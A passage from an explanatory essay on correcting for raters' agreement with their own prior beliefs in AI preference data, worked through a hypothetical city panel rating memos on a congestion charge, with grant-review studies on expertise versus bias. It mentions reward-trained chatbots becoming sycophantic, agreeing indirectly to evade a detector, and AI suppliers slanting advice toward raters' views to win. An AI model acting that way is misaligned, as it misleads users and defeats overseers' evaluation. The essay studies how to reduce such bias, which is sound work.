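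Reweighting gives 55% because it averages the two sides' probabilities, 70% and 40%. The covariate method gives 55.5% because it averages their log-odds and then converts the result to a probability. The gap grows when one side is nearly unanimous. If supporters had chosen response 1 in 95% of cases, reweighting would give 67.5% and the covariate method about 78%.

The reweighted figure describes a balanced panel, while the covariate figure describes an undecided rater, provided log-odds change linearly with agreement. If the two figures differ a lot, the developer should recruit some undecided raters and see what they choose.

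Reweighting is easier to add to an existing training process, and the developer only needs to know which side each rater is on. But the developer has to balance the sides separately for each question, because one set of weights would not suit every subject. For example, supporters of the charge may also mostly favour new housing, while raters overall are evenly split on schools.

For AlpacaEval, Dubois and colleagues tested a "length-balanced" win rate, which averages the results for longer and shorter answers separately and then combines them, much as the weights combine supporters and opponents. Its correlation with Chatbot Arena was 0.95, against 0.98 for the regression. It was also far easier to manipulate. Cutting answers short raised the win rate by 40.8 points, compared with 8.5 for the regression, because a group with only a few answers can have a large influence. The covariate method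 is therefore probably better for a one-sided panel, provided the developer can estimate *b* from many other comparisons.

Some weights proposed for other purposes could make the agreement problem worse. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) suggests giving less weight to inconsistent annotators and to items on which annotators disagree. This could favour committed partisans, who may be very consistent. It could also discount questions on which raters are bound to disagree, such as a congestion charge, where the developer most needs a correction.

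Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend checking preference data by factors such as the validity of users' claims, and reweighting it so that pressure to agree is not concentrated in cases where users need correcting. This suits factual questions, but on the congestion charge, a label of "valid" or "invalid" would reflect the view of whoever assigned it.

*Patterning in Practice* chooses weights by measuring how the trained model's properties respond when the weight on a single comparison changes. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) instead adds examples that pair responses with altered versions showing an unwanted feature, and labels the altered versions as worse. This works for flattery or padding because a developer can safely call them faults. But labelling every memo that agrees with a rater as worse would teach the reward model to prefer disagreement, which is no more reliable a sign of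 quality than agreement.

### Subtracting an agreement penalty

A developer who can't correct the choices can adjust the reward after the model has learned it. Shapira and colleagues derive a penalty for prompts in which the user's stance is false:

corrected reward = *r* − *λA*

*A* is 1 if the response endorses the user's stance and 0 if it corrects it. The size of the penalty is

*λ* = max{0, (1/*β*) log(*m*₁/*m*₀)}

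where *m*₁ is the average of e^(*βr*) over the original system's endorsing responses, and *m*₀ is the same average over its correcting responses. This is the smallest penalty that stops training from making the system agree more often than it did originally. If all endorsing responses have one reward and all corrections another, *λ* is simply the gap between them, or zero if corrections already have the higher reward.

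In the earlier example, endorsing responses had a reward of 1, nine in ten corrections had 0 and the tenth had 3. The penalty is 0.40 when *β* is 0.5. It falls to zero when *β* is 1, because the excellent corrections already outweigh the tilt. A fixed penalty chosen for gentler optimization would therefore be larger than necessary when *β* is 1.

Shapira and colleagues prove that, of all the systems that meet this limit, theirs is the closest to the one that ordinary training would produce. They did not train a system with the penalty, so they have not tested whether it preserves the other benefits of human feedback in practice. They cite an experiment by Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in which subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward reduced sycophancy under best-of-*N* selection. That result supports the general approach, but not the claim that this penalty does the least damage.

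The penalty also needs a reliable way to detect agreement. A chatbot can endorse a user's view without saying so, for example by mentioning only the evidence on one side. If the detector misses this, training may teach the chatbot to express agreement indirectly. The penalty also only prevents sycophancy from increasing, and does not reduce the sycophancy of the original chatbot.

A more basic obstacle for the city is that nobody knows which stance on the charge is false. The penalty also depends on the user's view, so it wouldn't correct a bias towards the 700 supporters when a user expressed no opinion. It can supplement the covariate or the weights but not replace them.

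*Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) defines sycophancy in a way the city could use without knowing the right answer. Under this definition, a system's response should stay the same when a user asserts authority, and should change when the evidence changes to support the opposite position. A developer could give the system two sets of traffic figures, one favourable to the charge and one not, and vary how strongly the user insists on a view. A reward based on these tests would not depend on raters' opinions of the charge, although someone would still have to judge whether the advice was good.

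### The records a correction needs

Most preference data sets lack the information needed to correct for raters' beliefs. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, describe which records analysts typically have. They hypothesize a different source of bias, that tired or distressed raters may make different choices, and propose an audit procedure but report no results. A developer correcting for agreement would still need many of the same records.

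| Record | Available to analysts? | Use in correcting for agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt, both responses and the choice | Typically | Training the reward model and identifying each response's conclusion |
| Time of each choice | Often | Estimating session length and finding sudden changes in choices |
| Rater's identity | Not reliably | Linking choices to a prior and counting how many come from one person |
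| Earlier tasks, workload and breaks | Usually not | Separating the effects of belief from those of working conditions |

The developer would have to add each rater's prior, the date on which it was recorded, and whether the rater wrote the prompt.

Working conditions matter because they may differ between raters on the two sides. Suppose most opponents of the charge work for one contractor, whose staff label distressing material all morning before they compare policy memos. If strain affects their choices, the analyst could mistake part of that effect for disagreement with the memo. With records of earlier tasks, the analyst could compare opponents who had done that work with opponents who had not.

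Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk also show why more data would not solve the problem. If 20% of choices come from raters under strain, and strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose a certain kind of response, the overall win rate for that kind of response rises by three points. Moving from 50% to 53% adds about 0.12 to the difference in rewards, however many choices the developer collects.

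The developer also needs to know which rater made each comparison to judge how precise its estimate is. If 100 raters each make ten of the 1,000 comparisons, and choices by the same rater have a correlation of 0.1, the standard formula for clustered data divides the sample by 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9. This reduces the effective sample after weighting from 840 to about 440.

The usual test of a reward model, which measures how well it predicts comparisons held back from training, can also hide the bias. If the held-back comparisons come from the same panel, in which 70% are supporters, a model that predicts a 61% win rate will fit them better than a corrected model that predicts 55%. The developer may then discard the corrected model because it doesn't reproduce the panel's bias. To avoid this, the developer should apply the same weights to the test comparisons or recruit a balanced panel for the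 test.

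## Does the adjustment remove expertise along with bias?

Every correction so far removes the whole agreement component. That would be a mistake if some raters agree with the advice because they know the subject. A teacher who knows that the answer to a sum is 12 gives more marks to pupils who write 12, and adjusting those marks for the teacher's prior would make them worthless. A transport economist who has studied congestion charges for 20 years is in a similar position, though she should be less certain. If she has good reasons to expect a charge to cut traffic, a memo that predicts a cut is more likely to be right than one that doesn't, and she should rate it higher.

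### The case for letting agreement count

People who know different things can reasonably judge the same memo differently, so a positive *b* doesn't show that anyone has made a mistake. Statisticians call an estimate biased when it tends to miss the truth in one direction. By that standard, the agreement component is a bias only if it makes ratings less accurate. Koehler found agreement effects among scientists, and gave both a Bayesian argument that these effects may be defensible and reasons against judging research that way.

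Economists have applied similar reasoning to the news. In *Media Bias and Reputation*, Gentzkow and Shapiro (2006) argue that a reader who doesn't know how good a source is will rationally infer that it is better when its reports fit what the reader already expected.

Suppose an AI adviser is equally likely to be good (right 90% of the time) or useless (right half the time). A rater who is 80% sure that the charge will cut traffic reads advice saying that it will. Given her beliefs, a good adviser had a 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% chance of giving that advice, and a useless one had a 50% chance. The probability that the adviser is good therefore rises from 50% to 74/(74 + 50), or 60%. If the adviser had predicted no cut, the probability would have fallen to 34%.

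This rater has reasoned correctly. But a rater who starts out giving the charge only a 20% chance of cutting traffic would be just as correct to move to 34% after reading the advice that took her to 60%. If the question has a yes-or-no answer, and 70 raters lean one way and 30 the other, then either 30 or 70 of them are giving extra credit to the wrong memo, though raters on either side can claim to be the well-informed ones.

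The argument also weakens as raters can check more for themselves. Gentzkow and Shapiro's reader has to judge the source by its report, whereas a rater can see at least part of a memo's reasoning. If she could check every figure and step, she would learn nothing more from the conclusion about how well the adviser had reasoned. It would still be useful evidence about things she can't check, such as whether the adviser left out studies that point the other way. Deans-Browne and colleagues asked people to rate the quality of 75-word arguments, which left little to take on trust, so this defence probably applies to only a small part of the effect they found.

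Even faultless raters can give an AI supplier a reason to tell them what they already believe. In Gentzkow and Shapiro's model, media firms slant their reports towards their customers' beliefs to build a reputation for quality, and this can leave everyone worse off. Firms slant less when customers receive independent evidence of the truth. The city's raters will get no such evidence for years, so a supplier that knew the panel's views would gain by agreeing with them.

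### How much agreement is worth

How much credit a rater should give for agreement depends on how often he or she is right. Suppose a question has a yes-or-no answer, the AI's advice is right 60% of the time, and the economist's prior is right 80% of the time. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so the AI is no more likely to be wrong when she is. The four possible outcomes have these probabilities:

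| | Economist right | Economist wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 0.48 | 0.12 |
| AI wrong | 0.32 | 0.08 |

The two agree when both are right or both are wrong. Advice that agrees with the economist is therefore right with probability 0.48/0.56 = 0.86, and advice that disagrees with her is right with probability 0.12/0.44 = 0.27. If she rated both kinds of advice equally, she would be ignoring evidence that the advice she agrees with is more likely to be right.

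For a rater whose prior is right half the time, each cell in the top row becomes 0.30 and each cell in the bottom row becomes 0.20. Advice is then right with probability 0.60 whether or not it agrees with the rater, so any extra credit this rater gives for agreement is an error.

Removing the whole agreement component means using 0.60 in every case. This is exactly right for the coin-tosser, but for the economist it discards the difference between 0.86 and 0.27.

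### Counting the same belief twice

The economist's knowledge may still inform the decision in another way. A mayor who reads the ratings will usually have heard what the city's experts think of the charge, and may well ask the economist directly. If her rating also includes her opinion, the mayor will count that opinion twice.

The error is easy to see in odds, because the odds from independent pieces of evidence multiply. A memo that is right 60% of the time gives odds of 1.5 to 1 in favour of its conclusion, and the economist's opinion gives odds of 4 to 1. When they agree, the odds are 1.5 × 4 = 6 to 1, or 86%. If the mayor mistakes that 86% for the reliability of the memo alone and then adds the economist's opinion, the odds become 6 × 4 = 24 to 1, or 96%. The mayor then believes the chance of being wrong is 4% when it is really 14%.

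The best reply to the objection is that the city recorded the economist's prior before she read anything, so it still has that prior after subtracting it from her rating. The city can report its experts' prior beliefs and their adjusted ratings of the memo separately, so the mayor can count each once.

The reply works only if somebody uses the recorded priors. If the mayor sees only the adjusted score, the economist's opinion is lost. The adjustment may also miss double counting that doesn't come from the raters. If the mayor and the AI system rely on the same consultant's forecast, the mayor will treat the system's agreement as confirmation, even though the forecast is the only evidence either of them has.

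### Expertise and bias in grant review

*Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* (Li, 2013) is the most detailed attempt to measure both expertise and bias. It analysed 93,558 applications from 1992 to 2005 for the main research grant of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research on the advice of committees of scientists. Li counted a reviewer as related to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. Such reviewers probably know the applicant's field well, but they may also want more money to go to it.

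Li separated the two by asking which applications benefit. A reviewer who merely favours her own field helps good and bad applications in that field equally. A reviewer who knows the field better helps the good ones and harms the bad ones. In simplified form, her regression was

chance of funding = *c* × quality + *u* × related reviewers + *v* × quality × related reviewers + everything else

Here *u* measures bias, because it changes the chance of funding regardless of the application's quality. Expertise appears in *v*, which makes funding depend more closely on quality.

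Li needed a measure of quality that also covered rejected applications. Applicants for this grant have to present substantial preliminary results, which they commonly publish even if the NIH rejects the application. She matched the title of each application with papers the applicant published within a year of the review, then counted how often other scientists later cited those papers. The grant is very unlikely to have paid for work published so soon. As a check, she compared funded and unfunded applications with the same score, which existed because some NIH institutes could afford to fund applications with lower scores than others could. The two groups did not differ systematically in measured quality.

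Reviewers tend to cite better scientists, so a simple comparison could make merit look like favouritism. To avoid this, Li compared applicants at the same meeting who had been cited by the same total number of reviewers but by different numbers of permanent committee members. Permanent members serve four-year terms and have more influence than temporary members, but the two groups have similar scientific records.

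Each additional related permanent member on a committee raised an applicant's chance of funding by 0.7 percentage points, or 3.1%. Li attributed 0.5 points (2.3%) of this increase to bias, about the same effect as raising quality by a quarter of a standard deviation. But committees also judged related applicants more accurately. An extra 100 future citations raised the chance of funding by 1.09 points for applicants with at least one related permanent member, compared with 0.67 points for those with none.

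She then simulated the decisions that committees would have made if they had treated these applicants as unrelated. About 2,500 applications changed status, and the grants funded in the simulation produced 2% to 3% fewer citations and publications than the real ones. The published version, *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (Li, 2017), concludes that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the costs of bias.

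Citations are an imperfect measure of quality, since researchers in a fashionable field may both review and cite each other's work generously, which would make favouritism look like insight. Li's comparison limits this problem by holding constant the number of reviewers who had cited each applicant, but it can't correct for a prejudice shared throughout medical science.

Li's result gives the city a good reason to keep experts on its panel but only a weak reason to leave their ratings unadjusted, because the adjustment mostly preserves the kind of expertise she measured. Her related reviewers were better at telling good applications from bad. In the city's terms, they had a larger *k*, the strength of a rater's response to quality, and subtracting *b* × agreement score doesn't change *k*. If the economist spots a faulty traffic model in memo A, her low score still counts after the adjustment.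 Li's simulation removed both *u* and *v*, so the loss of 2% to 3% came from ignoring everything that related reviewers contributed. Removing *u* alone might even have improved the NIH's choices.

The adjustment does remove the other kind of expertise, being right about the charge before reading any memo. Li's data provide little evidence about that, because her reviewers worked in the same field as the applicants but did not necessarily agree with them.

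Expertise and bias may be hard to separate in practice. In the American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017), Li says that asking reviewers for all their information without their conflicts of interest is a much harder problem than excluding them. In Kellogg Insight's *When the Experts Are Biased* (2013), she warns that bias may well outweigh expertise in other settings, such as financial regulation. The same could be true of a congestion charge if some of the city's planners expect to be paid for designing it.

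### Are experts harsher or kinder?

Other research on grants suggests that experts may score proposals more harshly. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues argue that scores depend systematically on the "intellectual distance" between a proposal and the evaluator's expertise. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding Applications*, Gallo, Sullivan and Glisson (2016) describe a blinded experiment in which reviewers closer to the subject gave harsher evaluations. They then looked for the same pattern in 1,450 ordinary evaluations of 725 biomedical applications, where reviewers knew who had applied. Reviewers who rated their own expertise more highly again tended to be harsher, although the seniority of reviewers and applicants could affect this.

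The city's models already account for this kind of harshness, known as severity. But severe planners could still favour the memo they agree with, so their low average scores don't prove they are impartial.

Franzoni, Guerini and Stanaj (2024), in *Expert predictions and errors in research funding decisions*, compared individual reviewers' scores with what happened later, following funded projects for at least five years. They studied 16,636 evaluations of 5,769 proposals to the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a large private funder of research. They measured expertise by comparing the text of each proposal with the reviewer's own publications. Only experts' scores predicted publications, citations and influence outside universities.

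But experts made large errors when they were enthusiastic. Many of the projects they scored highest later disappointed, although their lowest scores were generally accurate. Franzoni and colleagues suggest several explanations they did not test, including confirmation bias, an exaggerated sense of their own field's importance among experts, and deliberate promotion of weak proposals from that field. The researchers could observe outcomes only for funded proposals and had to correct for this statistically, and the foundation did not assign reviewers at random.

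If transport planners behave similarly, their criticism of a memo deserves more trust than their praise. An adjustment with a single *b* can't reflect this difference, because it treats agreement as raising a rating by as much as disagreement lowers it. With enough undecided raters for comparison, the city could estimate the two effects separately and remove more of one than of the other.

### Removing only part of the effect

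An analyst who knows how often a rater is right can work out how much of the agreement effect is justified. In the yes-or-no example, measured in log-odds, it is

justified effect = log[*p*/(1 − *p*)]

where *p* is now the share of such questions that the rater gets right. The economist's 80% gives 1.39. Adding 1.39 to the log-odds of advice that is right 60% of the time gives 86%, and subtracting it gives 27%, as in the table. For the coin-tosser, the justified effect is zero. Partial adjustment keeps the justified effect and removes the rest.

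The city can estimate *p* with calibration items. The answers must be things somebody has observed, such as the number of vehicles that entered another city's centre in a given month, and not the effect of that city's charge. Forecasts that the city can check within a few weeks are better, because raters may remember or look up old figures. A planner's past forecasts would also work if the city has a complete list rather than the planner's own selection.

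The items should have a balanced mix of answers. If traffic fell in 15 of 20 cases, a rater who supports every scheme and always predicts a fall would score 75% without any skill. Raters also shouldn't learn the answers until they have rated the memos, since that could change the beliefs the city has just recorded.

Short tests exaggerate differences between raters. Someone who gets 16 out of 20 right has probably had some luck. Suppose the typical rater gets 60% right, and the analyst gives that average as much weight as 20 answers. The estimate for this rater is then (16 + 12)/40 = 70%, and the justified effect is 0.85 instead of the 1.39 given by the raw score of 80%.

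Suppose this rater states how likely the AI's advice is to be right, and that agreement changes those answers by 2.0 in log-odds, more than twice the justified amount. For advice that is right 60% of the time overall, the three options give:

| | Advice agrees with rater | Advice disagrees with rater |
|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 92% | 17% |
| Partial adjustment | 78% | 39% |
| Full adjustment | 60% | 60% |

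The middle row is correct if the rater's errors are independent of the AI's. The unadjusted answers give too much weight to what the rater knows, and full adjustment removes that knowledge entirely.

The city's raters used a scale from 1 to 7, so the analyst also has to convert log-odds into points. Calibration items can help here too, if the raters score AI advice on them. Suppose that among undecided raters, advice that scores one point higher has twice the odds of being right. The justified effect in points is then log[*p*/(1 − *p*)]/log 2. The city's estimate of *b* was 0.6 points and memo A's raw lead was 0.88, so the result would depend on the panel's accuracy as follows:

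| Raters' accuracy | Justified part of *b* | Part to remove | Memo A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 55% | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.63 |
| 60% | 0.58 | 0.02 | 0.87 |

A difference of ten percentage points in a rater's accuracy determines whether the adjustment should remove all of the effect of their prior beliefs or almost none of it. The city would need a rater's answers to nearly 200 items to have an 80% chance of distinguishing someone who is right 60% of the time from someone who is guessing, and few raters would answer that many. Pooling the answers of 40 planners to the same 20 items helps less than it seems to, because an item that misleads one planner will probably mislead many of them.

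At 70% accuracy, the justified effect would be 1.22 points, twice the effect in the raters' actual ratings. The formula would then increase the effect of agreement instead of reducing it. An analyst would need very good evidence of the raters' skill before doing that, and it seems safer to leave the ratings unadjusted in that case.

The rater-specific slopes of an item-response model would show whether skilled raters give more credit for agreement than unskilled raters do, but they can't replace this calculation. How much credit a rater should give depends on how often that rater is right, which can't be learned from the memo ratings.

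### Where partial adjustment can fail

Skill at questions with known answers may not carry over to questions without them. A planner may predict next month's traffic well because they know about school holidays and roadworks, but that knowledge is little help in predicting how drivers would respond to a charge they have never paid. The city can choose questions that resemble the memos' claims, such as questions about traffic counts shortly after other cities changed their parking fees. It can't test the resemblance directly, because it doesn't know whether the memos' claims are correct.

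The calibration items don't test values. Clara may be the best forecaster on the panel, but she opposes the charge because of its effect on low-paid drivers, and her forecasting record doesn't make that judgment more or less correct. The analyst should therefore keep the score for agreement with a memo's traffic forecast separate from the score for agreement with its recommendation. Forecasting skill can justify part of the effect of agreeing with the forecast, but it can justify the effect of agreeing with the recommendation only where the recommendation follows from the forecast.

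Job titles would probably be a poor substitute for testing raters, even though testing is slow. In Franzoni and colleagues' data, reviewers who had published in *Science* or *Nature* had more influence over funding decisions, but their scores predicted results no better than other people's. The forecasting research they review has generally found that experts rarely predict better than simple algorithms, and that the best forecasters are hard to identify by their visible characteristics. They caution that many of these studies confuse knowledge of a subject with seniority, training or length of experience. Li found wide differences even among NIH committees, which are all made up of active scientists, and in the bottom quarter to third of committees, better applications were less likely to get funding. In the debate studies, too, judges with mainstream and sceptical views started out almost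 equally accurate on specific claims.

Relying on credentials would also invite cheating, or at least disputes. If most planners support the charge, a rule that keeps planners' agreement and removes everyone else's would favour memo A. Opponents could reasonably suspect that the city chose the rule for that reason.

Experts can also share an error. Planners take the same courses, read the same journals and use the same traffic models, so 32 planners who support the charge may amount to only a few independent opinions. Treating every rater as independent would greatly overstate the evidence. For example, if each of the 100 raters were right 60% of the time, independently of the others, a split of 70 to 30 would give odds of 1.5⁴⁰, or about 11 million to one, that the majority was right.

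The AI system has probably read those journals too, so it may share some of the economist's errors. Suppose she is still right 80% of the time and the AI 60%, but both are wrong in 16% of cases instead of the 8% expected by chance, which is a correlation of about 0.4 between their errors. Advice that agrees with her is then right 78% of the time, and advice that disagrees with her is right only 14% of the time, because the AI is rarely right when she is wrong. A formula that assumes independent errors would overestimate these figures as 86% and 27%. The city can look for shared errors by checking whether raters and the AI miss the same calibration items, though this would not reveal an error specific to congestion charges.

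### Choosing by what the rating is for

Full adjustment suits a city that is comparing AI suppliers, because the city wants to know which system reasons better and will use the winner on many other questions. A supplier shouldn't gain because its memo matches the panel's beliefs, and the incentive that Gentzkow and Shapiro describe gives it a reason to seek that match. Full adjustment is also right whenever the decision-maker will see the raters' beliefs separately, because any credit for agreement left in the ratings would count those beliefs twice.

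Partial adjustment is defensible when a single number has to combine the memo's merit with what the raters know, for instance in a system that automatically shows users only advice rated above a threshold. The claim should be factual, and the city should have tested the raters on similar questions. Without such a test, choosing how much agreement to keep is guesswork, and an analyst with a favourite memo can choose the amount that helps it. The city should at least set the rule before anyone sees the ratings.

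Leaving the ratings unadjusted makes sense when the city wants to measure agreement. If it needs to know how well residents will receive memo A, their existing opinions are part of the answer. No adjustment is also best when raters plainly know the truth, as pharmacists do when they rate advice about standard doses, because the coin-toss assumption behind full removal is clearly false for them.

Reward models are the hardest case, because developers train them on a mixture of all these questions. Suppose two replies about a standard dose are equally well written, but only one is correct. Raters choose the correct one because it matches what they know. A correction that removed the entire effect of agreement with raters' beliefs would train the reward model to score the two replies equally, so the AI system would be rewarded less for getting doses right. On the congestion charge, the same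 correction would stop the system from learning its raters' politics. A developer would need to sort its questions first, then apply the full correction to contested recommendations and little or none to settled facts. Some questions will fall between the two, and people who disagree about the charge may also disagree about which of its facts are settled.
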